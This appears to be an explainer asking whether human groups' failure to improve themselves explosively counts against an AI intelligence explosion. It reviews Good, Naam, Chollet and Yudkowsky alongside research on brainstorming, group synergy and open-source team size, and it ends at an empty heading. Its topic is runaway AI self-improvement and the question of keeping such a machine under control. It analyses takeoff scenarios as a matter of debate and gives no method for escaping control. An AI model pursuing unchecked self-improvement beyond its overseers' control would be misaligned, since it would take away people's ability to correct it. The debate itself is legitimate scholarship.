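# What group problem-solving research implies about recursive self-improvement

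## What is the argument from human groups against fast self-improvement?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design more capable machines, which design more capable ones in turn, faster and faster, until machine ability is far beyond the human level. The mathematician Irving John Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than any human engineer could, and its successors would design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the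 last invention people ever needed to make, Good wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control (quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*).

The process in Good's scenario is now called recursive self-improvement. A system improves itself recursively when its improvements make it better at producing further improvements. Many systems do this without causing an intelligence explosion, such as a workshop that uses its lathe to cut parts for a more precise lathe. An intelligence explosion is the special case in which the process speeds up and goes far beyond human ability.

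A system can grow quickly without its improvement loop speeding up. Suppose each turn of the loop doubles the system's ability, and call the length of a turn the generation time. If the generation time stays at two years, ability grows exponentially. It increases about a thousandfold in twenty years, but the tenth doubling takes as long as the first. Now suppose each turn takes half as long as the one before. The turns take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which sum to four, so on paper infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If $A$ is ability, the steady case is $dA/dt = kA$ and the runaway case is $dA/dt = kA^2$. Mathematicians call the runaway case hyperbolic growth, and the "singularity" of popular writing is the point where the curve goes to infinity.

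No physical process reaches that point. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect frictions to flatten such a curve into an S shape well before then, though they add that nobody knows where the frictions would set in for AI research. A "fast" transformation accelerates over months or a few years, and a slow one spreads over decades.

Even steady growth is fast in this field. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute" (processing power, adjusted for how efficiently programs use it) grows about tenfold a year. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, investment in them grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms need only about a third as much computation to reach the same result. Those rates come from a decade in which people did nearly all the research, and they measure growth in an input rather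 than in capability. If each new capability needs several times more compute than the last, tenfold growth in compute each year produces only linear growth in capability.

### The argument, premise by premise

Good's reasoning doesn't depend on the ultraintelligent thing being a machine, so it should also apply to a company. A company can do intellectual work that no individual can do, and finding better tools and methods for companies is intellectual work. By this reasoning, a company should be able to improve itself repeatedly, faster each time. Companies have existed for centuries, but none has done this.

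Written out, with "collective" for any group of people or AI agents considered as one problem-solver, the argument runs:

1. Collectives such as firms and sciences already solve problems that no individual could solve.
2. Some of them work on raising their own problem-solving ability, and the results feed back into that work.
3. None has taken off. No collective has improved itself at an ever faster rate until it left the rest of the world behind.
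4. So nobody should expect an AI slightly above the level of one person to take off either.

The premises support a weaker conclusion on their own and a stronger one only with a further assumption. If the premises hold, Good's "unquestionably" is wrong, because something can exceed any individual and work on itself without undergoing an intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad reaches a compatible verdict without appealing to companies, arguing that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions its defenders have not adequately supported. The stronger conclusion, that AI in particular will not take off, requires AI to resemble human collectives in whatever respect held them back, and most of the disagreement is about whether it does.

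A defender of Good can also object to the earlier premise that collectives exceed individuals, because Good's machine beats every person at every intellectual task and no firm does. The explainer *are corporations superintelligent* supports this objection with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between speed, quality and collective superintelligence. Corporations come closest to the collective kind. They can design every part of a smartphone because the job divides into pieces small enough for individuals to do at the same time. Hiring more people does not make any of them think faster. The premise is therefore true of divisible work, but much shakier for work that one person has to do alone.

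### Corporations, civilisation and cognitive tools

Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer and software engineer, made this argument in guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog in early 2014. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he wrote that corporations are entities of vastly greater than human intelligence that are already working to augment that intelligence, and that "not one has achieved transcendence". His main example is the chip maker Intel, which applies the brainpower of tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to designing better processors. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes a 2010 version in which Naam explained the loop more fully. Faster chips let Intel run more sophisticated simulations, and its design software takes over more of the work from the hundreds of engineers on each chip. The resulting better chips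 go into the computers that design their successors.

This is recursive self-improvement by any reasonable definition, and it helped drive Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. But as Naam points out, the doubling time stayed roughly constant, and the industry kept it constant only by employing more and more researchers. Intel is therefore an example of the steady curve, but the case doesn't show why the curve stayed steady. One part of Intel's loop, the engineers, hardly improved. Software took over some of their work, but they did the rest at the speed of human thought. An AI that designs AIs may have no such fixed part, or it may have a different one, such as the time it takes to build a chip factory.

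Naam also expected that the first machine smarter than a person would appeal to employers but still be far less capable than the tens or hundreds of thousands of people whose work went into it and its hardware. Naam calculated how the gains might shrink from one round of self-improvement to the next if designing intelligence gets disproportionately harder. Like Naam, Genewein and colleagues now use large groups as the benchmark, defining superintelligence as systems more capable than large human organisations. The argument from groups is about machines in the wide range between one clever person and that level. William Hertling was not persuaded, and in *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014) likened the whole question to Drake's equation for extraterrestrial life, a string of probabilities that nobody knows with enough precision.

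Magnus Vinding extends Naam's point from the firm to the world economy. Even Intel depends on suppliers, power stations and customers it does not control. Vinding argues that if a million times as many agents suddenly started writing better software, hardware production and energy would soon become the bottleneck, and the question would become whether the economy can grow explosively. He grants that the world economy's growth rate has jumped before.

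François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in the 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that the self-improving system is civilisation itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered it point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which reproduces much of the essay. Chollet begins by arguing that intelligence does not belong to the brain alone. A person's ability to solve problems depends on a body, an upbringing and a surrounding culture, and most of it is outside the brain, in books, computers and other people. No individual could build an AI from nothing, though billions of brains accumulating knowledge over thousands of years may manage it. Chollet infers that a superhuman AI would be in the same position as an individual person today, able to contribute to civilisation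 but not to produce its own superior alone.

No human can do it alone because one brain can hold only so much and one person lives only so long. A superhuman AI is by assumption different in at least some of those respects, so the inference from humans to AI is weaker than the observation about humans.

Chollet's better argument is about science, and Chollet makes it most clearly in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*François Chollet*). Science produces technology, including better instruments and computers, which speeds up science. Chollet calls science the closest thing we have to a self-improving superhuman AI. Yet it consumes exponentially more people and equipment, while Chollet thinks its output grows only linearly. (The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, disagrees, arguing that science has accelerated because progress feeds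 progress.) Chollet argues that no part of a system improves in isolation, because when one part speeds up, another becomes the bottleneck. For example, a device whose engine pushes harder the faster it goes still reaches a top speed, because air resistance rises too, and if someone removes the air, some other limit takes over. In science, the resistance comes from the work of coordinating more researchers, the growing body of knowledge a newcomer must absorb, and experiments that cost more because scientists have already run the cheap ones. Chollet offers this argument as an intuition and says it proves nothing.

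Ted Chiang, a science-fiction author, makes a similar argument in the *New Yorker* essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" (2021), but focuses more on tools than on friction. In the passage excerpted in Choe Lab's *Why AI cannot make themselves smarter?* (2021), Chiang observes that simple tools make complex tools possible, and that this holds for cognitive tools, such as double-entry bookkeeping and the Cartesian coordinate system, as well as physical ones. In this account, people today are no more intelligent than their ancestors, but they have more cognitive tools and use them to invent more powerful ones. Recursive self-improvement is therefore real, and it happens "at the level of human civilization as a whole". *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), a scholarly paper, draws the same distinction in different terms, separating the intelligence of an individual from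 "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with the help of artefacts.

Chiang's argument counts against a lone machine that rewrites itself in a laboratory. It is weaker against a very large population of machines that invent and share tools, because such a population might go through the same process as civilisation at machine speed. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) take almost exactly that view in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They hold that every earlier "intelligence explosion" came from a new form of social organisation, never from an upgrade to individual brains. Their examples are language, which let knowledge accumulate across generations, and later writing, law and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy, but the system still worked. This much is consistent with Chiang's argument. But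 Evans and colleagues expect another explosion, produced by billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents that can copy themselves, split up a task and merge the results. The premise that intelligence is collective therefore does not imply slow progress without a further claim about how well collectives work.

### Three factual claims inside the argument

People usually add some mixture of three claims about the world, any of which could be true while the others were false.

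One proposed reason human groups have not taken off is that they gain little from size. Psychologists call the gap between what a group could achieve with its members' abilities and what it does achieve "process loss". Yudkowsky's example is the chess game in which Garry Kasparov, the world's best player, beat thousands of opponents who coordinated in an online forum led by four chess masters. One game is thin evidence, and choosing a chess move is hard to divide among people, but the claim is serious, and it causes trouble for the argument it is meant to support. If a firm of ten thousand loses most of its brainpower to meetings and misunderstandings, it is not much more intelligent than a gifted individual, so its failure to take off is weak evidence about a mind that is far more intelligent. If the firm pools its brainpower well, its failure to take off is stronger evidence, but process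 loss cannot be the reason for it.

Another claim is that research yields less and less per person. Research productivity, the rate of progress in a field divided by the research effort put into it, can fall because researchers get in each other's way or because the remaining discoveries are harder to make. Chollet's list of frictions includes both kinds of problem. Coordination and long training are difficulties that depend on who is doing the research, so a different kind of researcher might avoid them. But an AI would still face more expensive experiments and scarcer discoveries, because these come from the subject being studied.

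Premise 3 is that collectives have not raised their own intelligence. Critics of the intelligence explosion do not fully agree on this. Naam finds no takeoff in corporations, while Chollet and Chiang find that civilisation has been improving itself for a very long time. These positions are consistent only if the premise means that no collective has improved itself *fast*, and whether that is true depends heavily on the timescale. Civilisation's progress is gradual relative to a human career, but the last few centuries look rather like an explosion relative to the two or three hundred thousand years our species has existed.

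The opposing view is that much of this record is accurate but reflects the limits of human brains and institutions, not of problem-solving as such. Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet that science has advanced at a linear pace in recent history, but blames human bureaucracies, which a single unified agent would not have. People also exchange ideas slowly, through speech, and cannot copy what they know into their children. Yudkowsky therefore sees no reason to derive general laws from "squishy little brains yelling at each other". His favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no human games and surpassed all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself. Go is a favourable case, because a program can play millions of games without waiting for anything outside the computer, whereas AI research has to wait for experiments. Yudkowsky allows for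 this with a thought experiment in which AI researchers think a thousand times faster but their computers stay the same, and progress might speed up only fiftyfold. That figure is a guess, and the true one depends on how much of the delay in AI research comes from the people and how much from the experiments.

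## Do small groups solve problems better than their members?

For about a century, psychologists have given the same problems to groups and to individuals and compared the results. These studies are better evidence of how well people pool their brainpower than one lost chess game. Whether the groups do better depends heavily on which individuals they are compared with.

A group can outperform its average member just by leaving the problem to whoever is best at it, so this is weak evidence of good teamwork. Outperforming the best member is harder. Most researchers now use a nominal group as the benchmark, which is the same number of people working separately, whose results the experimenter pools afterwards. Because the two groups are the same size, any difference must come from the interaction. If the task is to list ideas, the experimenter merges the lists and removes duplicates. If it is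 a puzzle with one answer, the nominal group succeeds when any member does, so beating it means beating its best member. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) calls beating the average member "weak synergy" and beating the best one "strong synergy". Earlier researchers often found weak synergy and rarely found strong synergy.

### Shaw's puzzles and the nominal-group benchmark

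In 1932 the psychologist Marjorie Shaw published an experiment that social scientists cited for decades as proof that groups are superior. She gave three puzzles to students in a social psychology class, 21 working alone and 20 in five groups of four. In one puzzle, three jealous husbands and their wives have to cross a river in a small boat, and in another, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries. The third was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs one at a time and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. The groups succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts and the individuals in 5 of 63.

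Shaw attributed the groups' success to discussion. On some later problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer usually rejected them. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016), a survey from an organization that studies the future of AI, treats this error correction as one possible reason groups have an advantage.

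But four people would do better than one even if they never spoke. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, worked out how much better. Suppose a randomly chosen person solves a problem with probability $p$, and so fails with probability $1-p$. If $n$ such people work separately, they all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is therefore

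$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 30% of individuals solve a problem, four people working separately include a solver $1 - 0.7^4 = 76\%$ of the time. A real group of four that solves it 76% of the time has therefore gained nothing from talking, even though it does far better than an individual. The same formula gives the chance that at least one run succeeds when an AI model is run many times on the same problem. Both uses assume that somebody can recognise the right answer, which is why Lorge and Solomon limited the formula to "eureka" problems, where a solution is obvious once someone has proposed it.

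Applied to Shaw's data, the formula gives these predictions:

| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Prediction for four people working separately | Groups that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands and wives | 3 of 21 (14%) | 46% | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 (0%) | 0% | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 21 (10%) | 33% | 2 of 5 (40%) |

On two of the puzzles, the groups' lead over the prediction is small enough to be chance. The missionaries puzzle is the exception, because three groups solved it and no individual did. But the three puzzles aren't independent tests, because all eight successes came from the same three groups of students. Two of those groups solved every puzzle and the third solved two, while two other groups solved none.

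Lorge and Solomon also showed how a group could solve a problem that none of its members can. In their example, a puzzle has two stages, and 15% of people can do both, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither. A random group of four includes someone who can do the whole puzzle about 48% of the time. In another 13% of groups, nobody can do all of it, but one member can do the first stage and another the second. The total of 61% is close to the 60% that Shaw observed on the first puzzle. This shows that pooling partial abilities would be enough to explain Shaw's result, with no further benefit from discussion. The match doesn't confirm the model, because Lorge and Solomon chose the percentages to fit that result.

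### Process loss

Groups can also fall short of the benchmark. The psychologist Ivan Steiner called this shortfall process loss and divided it into coordination loss, when people who are all trying hard get in one another's way, and motivation loss, when people try less hard because they are in a group.

The classic example of process loss is a nineteenth-century experiment in which Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, had people pull on a rope. He found that the average pull per person fell as the team grew. Psychologists long knew the work only second-hand, until Kravitz and Martin (1986) located the original article and described it in *Ringelmann rediscovered*. Either kind of loss could explain Ringelmann's result, since a team loses force both when its members pull out of step and when they ease off.

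Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, repeated the task with teams of up to six. The average pull per person dropped as the team grew from one person to two and then three, but adding a fourth, fifth or sixth made no significant further difference. They then ran a second experiment to separate coordination loss from motivation loss. According to FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, an open teaching resource, people who only believed that others were pulling with them also pulled less hard. They had no teammates to coordinate with, so at least part of the loss came from lower motivation.

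### Why brainstorming groups produce fewer ideas

Brainstorming is closer to research than rope-pulling is, and the losses from working in groups are larger. Alex Osborn, who popularised the method, claimed in 1957 that the average person could think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. A year later, Donald Taylor and colleagues tested this and found that nominal groups of four (four people working alone, with their ideas pooled) produced almost twice as many different ideas as real groups. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the four ties all involved groups of two. In an experiment with groups of five, seven and nine, the gap widened as the groups grew.

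Diehl and Stroebe tested three possible causes: people might leave the work to others, fear the group's judgement, or lose ideas while waiting to speak.

To test whether people coast in groups, Diehl and Stroebe told some participants that the experimenters would assess each person's ideas individually. This raised the output of real groups of four from about 24 ideas to 32. But nominal groups, whose members worked alone and had their ideas pooled, produced 84 with the same instruction, and more than four times as many good ideas. Fear of judgement clearly affected people working alone, who produced fewer ideas when they expected judges or fellow students to evaluate them. But when Diehl and Stroebe added the same threat of evaluation to both group and solitary sessions, the large gap between the two remained.

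To isolate the effect of waiting to speak, the researchers put four students in separate rooms, each with a microphone and a panel of four lights, one per student. A sensor switched on a student's light whenever that student spoke. Some students heard the others through earphones and had to stay silent while anyone else's light was on, as people wait their turn in a conversation. Some followed the same rule but heard nothing. The rest could ignore the lights and talk whenever they liked. Ordinary groups and ordinary solitary sessions served as controls.

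| Condition | Different ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Ordinary group | 56 |
| Separate rooms, waiting, hearing the others | 38 |
| Separate rooms, waiting, hearing nothing | 46 |
| Separate rooms, no waiting | 103 |
| Ordinary solitary session | 106 |

The waiting rule alone cut output by more than half, even when students heard nothing distracting and knew the others could not hear their ideas. Each condition had only three sets of four students, but the gap was still statistically significant.

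Most of the brainstorming loss comes from the rule that one person speaks at a time, but it is less clear why waiting to speak hurts brainstorming. The ordinary groups weren't short of time, since talk filled only 73% of the session. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in mind at once, so someone holding on to one may not develop another. They also suggest that people in a conversation feel free to relax while others fill the silence. They advised having people come up with ideas alone and then meet to evaluate them. A group can also avoid the waiting by writing ideas down.

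### Problems on which groups beat their best members

Groups do better on problems where members can check each other's reasoning than on brainstorming, where each member can list ideas without the others. Laughlin and colleagues (2006), in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, used a code-breaking task in which each of ten letters stands for a different digit. On each trial, the solvers propose a sum in letters, such as A + B, and receive the answer in letters. They then guess what one or more of the letters stand for and learn whether they are right. A well-chosen sum reveals a lot. For instance, if A + B has a two-letter answer, the first letter of that answer must stand for 1, because two different digits never add up to 20.

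The experiment involved 760 students, as Jarrett (2006) reports in *Three-person groups best for problem-solving*. Groups of three, four and five showed strong synergy, needing fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals working alone and proposing more complex equations. But pairs did no better than two people working separately, according to Scientific American, and groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, also found that groups of three beat the best member of a nominal group on similar number puzzles.

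Laughlin and colleagues counted trials rather than time, so a long argument over which equation to try did not count against a group. The group advantage also depends on the task. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups of four trying to work out a hidden rule matched the best of four individuals at rejecting implausible hypotheses, but only the second-best at finding the correct one. On that task, members were better at recognising wrong hypotheses than correct ones.

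Almaatouq and colleagues tested whether groups gain more as problems get harder. Participants assigned students to dormitory rooms, trying to satisfy as many preferences as possible while following rules such as keeping two particular students apart. The simplest version had six students, four rooms and two rules, while a much harder one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. The researchers first tested everyone alone. Then 196 groups of three and 234 individuals worked through five versions of differing complexity, in random order. The "best" individual was the person who had done best in the earlier test, just as a manager would choose someone for a job based on past performance.

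The groups' solutions scored higher than the average individual's but slightly lower than those of the individuals with the best earlier scores. On the hardest version of the problem, groups were as fast as the fastest individuals and had the highest score per minute. On the easiest version, their score per minute was lower than that of the best individuals. The time-stamped records suggest that this is because the time groups saved in reaching a good solution grew with the difficulty of the problem, while their delays stayed roughly fixed. At every level of difficulty, groups kept exploring after they had found their best solution, and then took longer to agree to submit. Groups also failed to submit the best solution they had found about 14% of the time, compared with 6% for the highest-scoring individuals.

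Score per minute favours groups, because it counts a minute of three people's work as one minute. In Taylor and Faust's 1952 study of Twenty Questions, groups finished sooner than individuals, but Diehl and Stroebe quote the study's conclusion that individuals did better per minute of labour. Both measures matter for self-improvement, because elapsed time determines how long each cycle takes and labour determines how much it costs. A fast but inefficient group might still speed up the loop if extra workers were cheap.

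*The Task Space* (Hu, Whiting and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic test so far. It tested 1,231 people, working alone or in groups of three or six, on 20 tasks at three levels of complexity each. Groups beat a random member of a nominal group in 93% of the conditions, but beat the best member in only 26%. Their results ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better. Groups again showed weak synergy on room assignment, and it grew with complexity, but in a Whac-a-Mole game they did relatively worse as the task got harder. A single experiment can therefore support almost any view of groups, depending on the task. Even the best result is modest, given that each group had at least three times as many people as the individual it was compared with.

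### Is there a general intelligence of groups?

All of these comparisons measure how a group performs on one task at a time. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues tested whether some groups do better across many kinds of task. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor, general intelligence. Woolley's team gave groups of three a varied set of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral dilemmas and negotiation, and found a similar factor that accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores. For individuals the factor usually accounts for 30% to 50%, according to *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, a later paper on the group factor.

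The factor was surprisingly weakly related to the members' own intelligence. According to the summary in *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024), its correlation was only 0.15 with the members' average IQ and 0.19 with the highest IQ in the group. It correlated more strongly, at 0.52, with performance on a complex task outside the original set. Groups scored higher when members took more equal turns in conversation and were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups with more women also scored higher, which Woolley's team attributed to women's higher average scores on the eyes test.

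If this is right, a group could become more intelligent by changing how its members work together, even if no member became more intelligent. That would be good news for human self-improvement, since it is easier to change how people work together than to change their brains.

Critics have disputed both parts of the finding. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed published data in 2017 and concluded that the evidence for a single general factor was weak. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta accepted that groups differ in general ability but found that the members' average IQ explained about 80% of the differences, whereas the original correlation of 0.15 corresponds to about 2%.

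Riedl and colleagues replied in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021) with combined data from 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, which explained 44% of the variation on average. How members collaborated predicted it best, followed by individual skill and then the make-up of the group. Individual skill had a clearer role than it had in 2010. However, Rowe, Hattie and Munro point out that all 22 studies came from the team's own research programme, and that the analysis left out other researchers' published studies, most of which conflict with its findings.

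Estimates from outside the team are lower. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) combined eight samples in *g versus c* and found a correlation of 0.26 between the factor and performance on other group tasks, half the 2010 figure. Only four studies, covering 366 groups, had controlled for the members' own intelligence. Rowe, Hattie and Munro tested 29 small groups and found that two factors fitted the results better than one, but the sample is too small to settle the matter. Collaboration probably affects how well a group performs, but it is doubtful that it matters much more than who is in the group.

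### Solving a problem and getting better at solving problems

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose the problem, the members and the rules, then measured performance over minutes or hours. A group trying to improve itself would choose its own methods and members, and use what it gained in one round to do better in the next. None of the groups in the experiments described here had more than nine people, whereas firms and scientific fields can have thousands.

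A few results do concern learning. Lorge and Solomon noticed that two of Shaw's groups solved all three puzzles while no individual solved more than one. They suggested that groups might carry more over from one problem to the next than individuals do, and called for an experiment to check. More recently, *Cognitive synergy in groups and group-to-individual transfer of decision-making competencies* found that people who had worked in groups with strong synergy became better at making decisions on their own. This amounts to one round of an improvement loop, in which the group improves its own members. The loop would speed up only if the improved members produced a larger gain in the next round, or the same gain in less time, which the experiment did not test.

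Brainstorming shows why one improvement doesn't necessarily lead to another. A group can roughly double its output of ideas if its members stop taking turns and work separately. But it can make that change only once, so doubling its output again would require a different change. The extra ideas would help the group find one only if some of them were about how to have better ideas, whereas Diehl and Stroebe's students were generating ideas about unemployment in Germany.

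## What happens when groups grow to hundreds or thousands?

A firm or a scientific field has problems that a group of three hardly notices, and one of them is keeping everybody informed. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of people available to do the work. A group of $n$ people contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 5 people form 10 pairs, 50 form 1,225, and 5,000 form about 12.5 million.

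Suppose each member of a team spends half an hour of a 40-hour week keeping up with each colleague. In a team of five, this takes each person two hours, which leaves 38 for work. In a team of 41, it takes 20 hours, or half the week. The team's total working time peaks at about that size, and every further recruit reduces it. At 81 people, nobody has any time left. Real organisations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. A hierarchy in which everyone below the top has one boss connects 50 people with only 49 links. But messages then pass through several people, lose detail and pile up with whoever is busiest.

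Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, described a related problem in *The Mythical Man-Month* in 1975. Brooks's law holds that "adding manpower to a late project makes it later". New programmers need training, and the people who train them have to stop writing the software. Someone also has to redivide the remaining work. Brooks admitted that the law was an outrageous oversimplification. It is partly about timing, since a team that is large from the start does not have to train people just before a deadline. Gut and Goldman explain in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) that Brooks recommended a "surgical team", in which a few highly specialised developers make most of the changes and everybody else supports them.

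People can also waste effort by exploring the same ideas. Suppose a problem has 100 promising approaches and each researcher picks one at random. A hundred researchers will try about 63 of them, and two hundred will try about 87, so the second hundred add far fewer than the first. Real researchers read the same papers and favour the same approaches, so they probably overlap even more.

### Kasparov versus the World

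The chess game that Yudkowsky uses as evidence of process loss involved all of these problems. In June 1999 Garry Kasparov began a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to play. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries joined the World Team, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Three years earlier another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a team of internet voters, so the host, Microsoft, gave the World Team more help. After each of Kasparov's moves, four young chess stars had 12 hours to write recommendations. The public then had 18 hours to discuss the options on a forum and vote, and the team played whichever move got the most votes.

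On the tenth move Irina Krush, a 15-year-old member of the panel, found a move that nobody had played in a recorded game, and it opened up the position. Krush then kept a tree of the variations analysed on the forum, adding suggestions and refutations as they came in. The tree reduced duplicated search and gave voters a detailed argument for the move Krush recommended. Much stronger players, including grandmasters in St Petersburg, began sending Krush their ideas. Voters followed Krush's advice on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

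At that point the game was a draw with best play, as later computer analysis proved. On move 54 the team followed Krush again, but this time the recommended move gave Kasparov a forced win. The other three panellists had recommended moves that would have held the draw. On move 58 Krush's email went astray and a weaker move won the vote, though the better one would have lost too. Microsoft threw out the votes for move 59 because of ballot stuffing. The World Team resigned in October, after four months and 62 moves. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into any other game.

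In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) accepts that having many players helped, since the team played far better than its strongest members could have alone. But five thousand brains, with about $10^{18}$ synapses (connections between nerve cells), still lost to one brain with $10^{14}$. Yudkowsky argues that this happened because people can share thoughts only through speech and writing. A player who had analysed a position could not copy that state of mind into a hundred teammates, have each of them explore a variation, and then merge the results. The team also could not copy its best player's skill.

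Yudkowsky later added a footnote with a correction: Kasparov had been reading the World Team's forum during the game, while the team had no access to Kasparov's analysis. Yudkowsky wrote that this "weakens the degree of evidence substantially". The team coordinated through that forum, so sharing ideas there also revealed its plans to Kasparov. The synapse count is misleading too, because many of the voters weren't good enough at chess to add anything. The game is better evidence that crowds need organisation than that they are stupid. With a forum, a shared record and a trusted coordinator, thousands of people came close to a draw with the best player in the world, but relying on one coordinator made the team vulnerable to that person's mistakes.

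### Crisis maps and open-source software

Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016), in *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, ran a controlled experiment with larger teams than psychologists usually study. They recreated a job that volunteers had done for the United Nations in December 2012, after Typhoon Pablo struck the Philippines. Participants searched 1,567 tweets for reports of damage, such as a washed-out bridge, and put each event on a map. The researchers recruited people online and assigned them at random to 47 teams, of which 18 had one member and the four largest had 32 each. Each team had an hour and a chat system, but no instructions on how to organise itself.

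People in teams put in less effort than people working alone, partly because they chose easier and less productive parts of the job. But they collaborated more as the teams grew, which more than made up for the lost effort. The largest teams, with 32 people, outperformed the nominal-group benchmark of the same number of people working independently. They also performed about as well as the original volunteers, who had worked over a 12-hour period. There were only four teams of 32, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The task also suits large teams, because people can handle most tweets separately and need to talk mainly in cases such as two reports describing the same flooded road.

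Open-source software projects provide data on much larger teams. In *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) studied 164 projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors. They divided each project's history into five-day windows and compared the number of active developers with the number of commits, the batches of changes that developers submit. They modelled output as proportional to $c^a$, where $c$ is the number of active developers. If $a$ is 1, doubling the team doubles its output. They found an average $a$ of about 4/3, so doubling the team multiplies output by $2^{4/3}$, or about 2.5.

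Sornette and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that commits prompt further commits, for instance when a developer fixes a bug in someone else's work. The other is that a few people write most of the code, so a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptionally productive. The second effect would raise average output per person even in a nominal group, whose members never communicate. The five-day windows raise another doubt. Just before a release, more developers may be active and each may work harder, in which case the deadline would explain the correlation.

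In 2016 Ingo Scholtes and colleagues reported the opposite result for 58 projects with more than 50 developers each. They counted anyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days as a team member, and measured output over seven days. According to the exponents that Maillart and Sornette (2016) quote in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, each doubling of the team cut commits per active developer by about 15% and commits per team member by about 40%. The second drop is larger because a smaller share of a large team is active in any given week.

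Maillart and Sornette replied that the two studies had looked at different kinds of project. In their data, output grew more than proportionally with team size only up to 30 to 50 active developers, and most of their projects were small. Gut and Goldman tested this explanation by applying both methods to both sets of projects. The table shows how many projects had more-than-proportional growth.

| | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
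|---|---|---|
| Sornette's method | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Scholtes's method | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |

The method mattered much more than the choice of projects. Gut and Goldman found a bias in each team's method. Sornette's team had averaged only the periods with a statistically clear relationship between team size and output, which excluded many periods when the relationship was weak. Scholtes's team had included each project's first days on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. Projects often start there when one or two people upload code that took months to write, which makes small teams look much more productive than they are. After correcting both problems, Gut and Goldman still found more-than-proportional growth in about 85% of all the projects with Sornette's method and about 37% with Scholtes's.

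Much of the remaining gap may come from how team members are counted. A five-day count leaves out everyone who did nothing that week, while a 295-day count includes people who may have left months ago. Inactive volunteers cost nothing, so it hardly matters whether they are counted. But a firm has to pay its idle staff, so a count that includes them better reflects what it gets for its money.

Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, tried to settle the dispute with 201 projects, chosen to cover team sizes from 2 to 1,711. Scholtes was one of the researchers, so this is not an independent check. Output per member fell with team size on all eight of their measures, which ranged from the number of commits to the complexity of the code that developers changed. Their results imply that each doubling of the team cuts output per member by 13% to 21%. The drop is 22%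 to 30% if the researchers hold constant the number of colleagues whose code each developer edits and the share of editing done on other people's code. The 13% to 21% range is the better guide to what happens as a team grows, because growth usually changes who works with whom.

Total output still rises as teams grow. At those rates, ten times as many developers produce about five or six times as much code. Team size also explains less than 15% of the variation between teams, so a well-run large team can be more productive than a badly run small one. Developers who mostly edited their own code were more productive, which suggests that large projects do better when they divide the code into parts that different people can own. *Oops!... I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis with four data-extraction tools and found the link between larger teams and lower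 productivity with all of them, though its strength sometimes varied.

All of these studies measure how much code people change, which is a poor measure of how useful the changes are. Evidence from industry is less clear. Gut and Goldman describe a study by Lavazza and colleagues that measured what the software could do instead of how much code changed. In most cases, it found no reliable effect of scale in either direction.

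### Large teams develop ideas and small teams disrupt them

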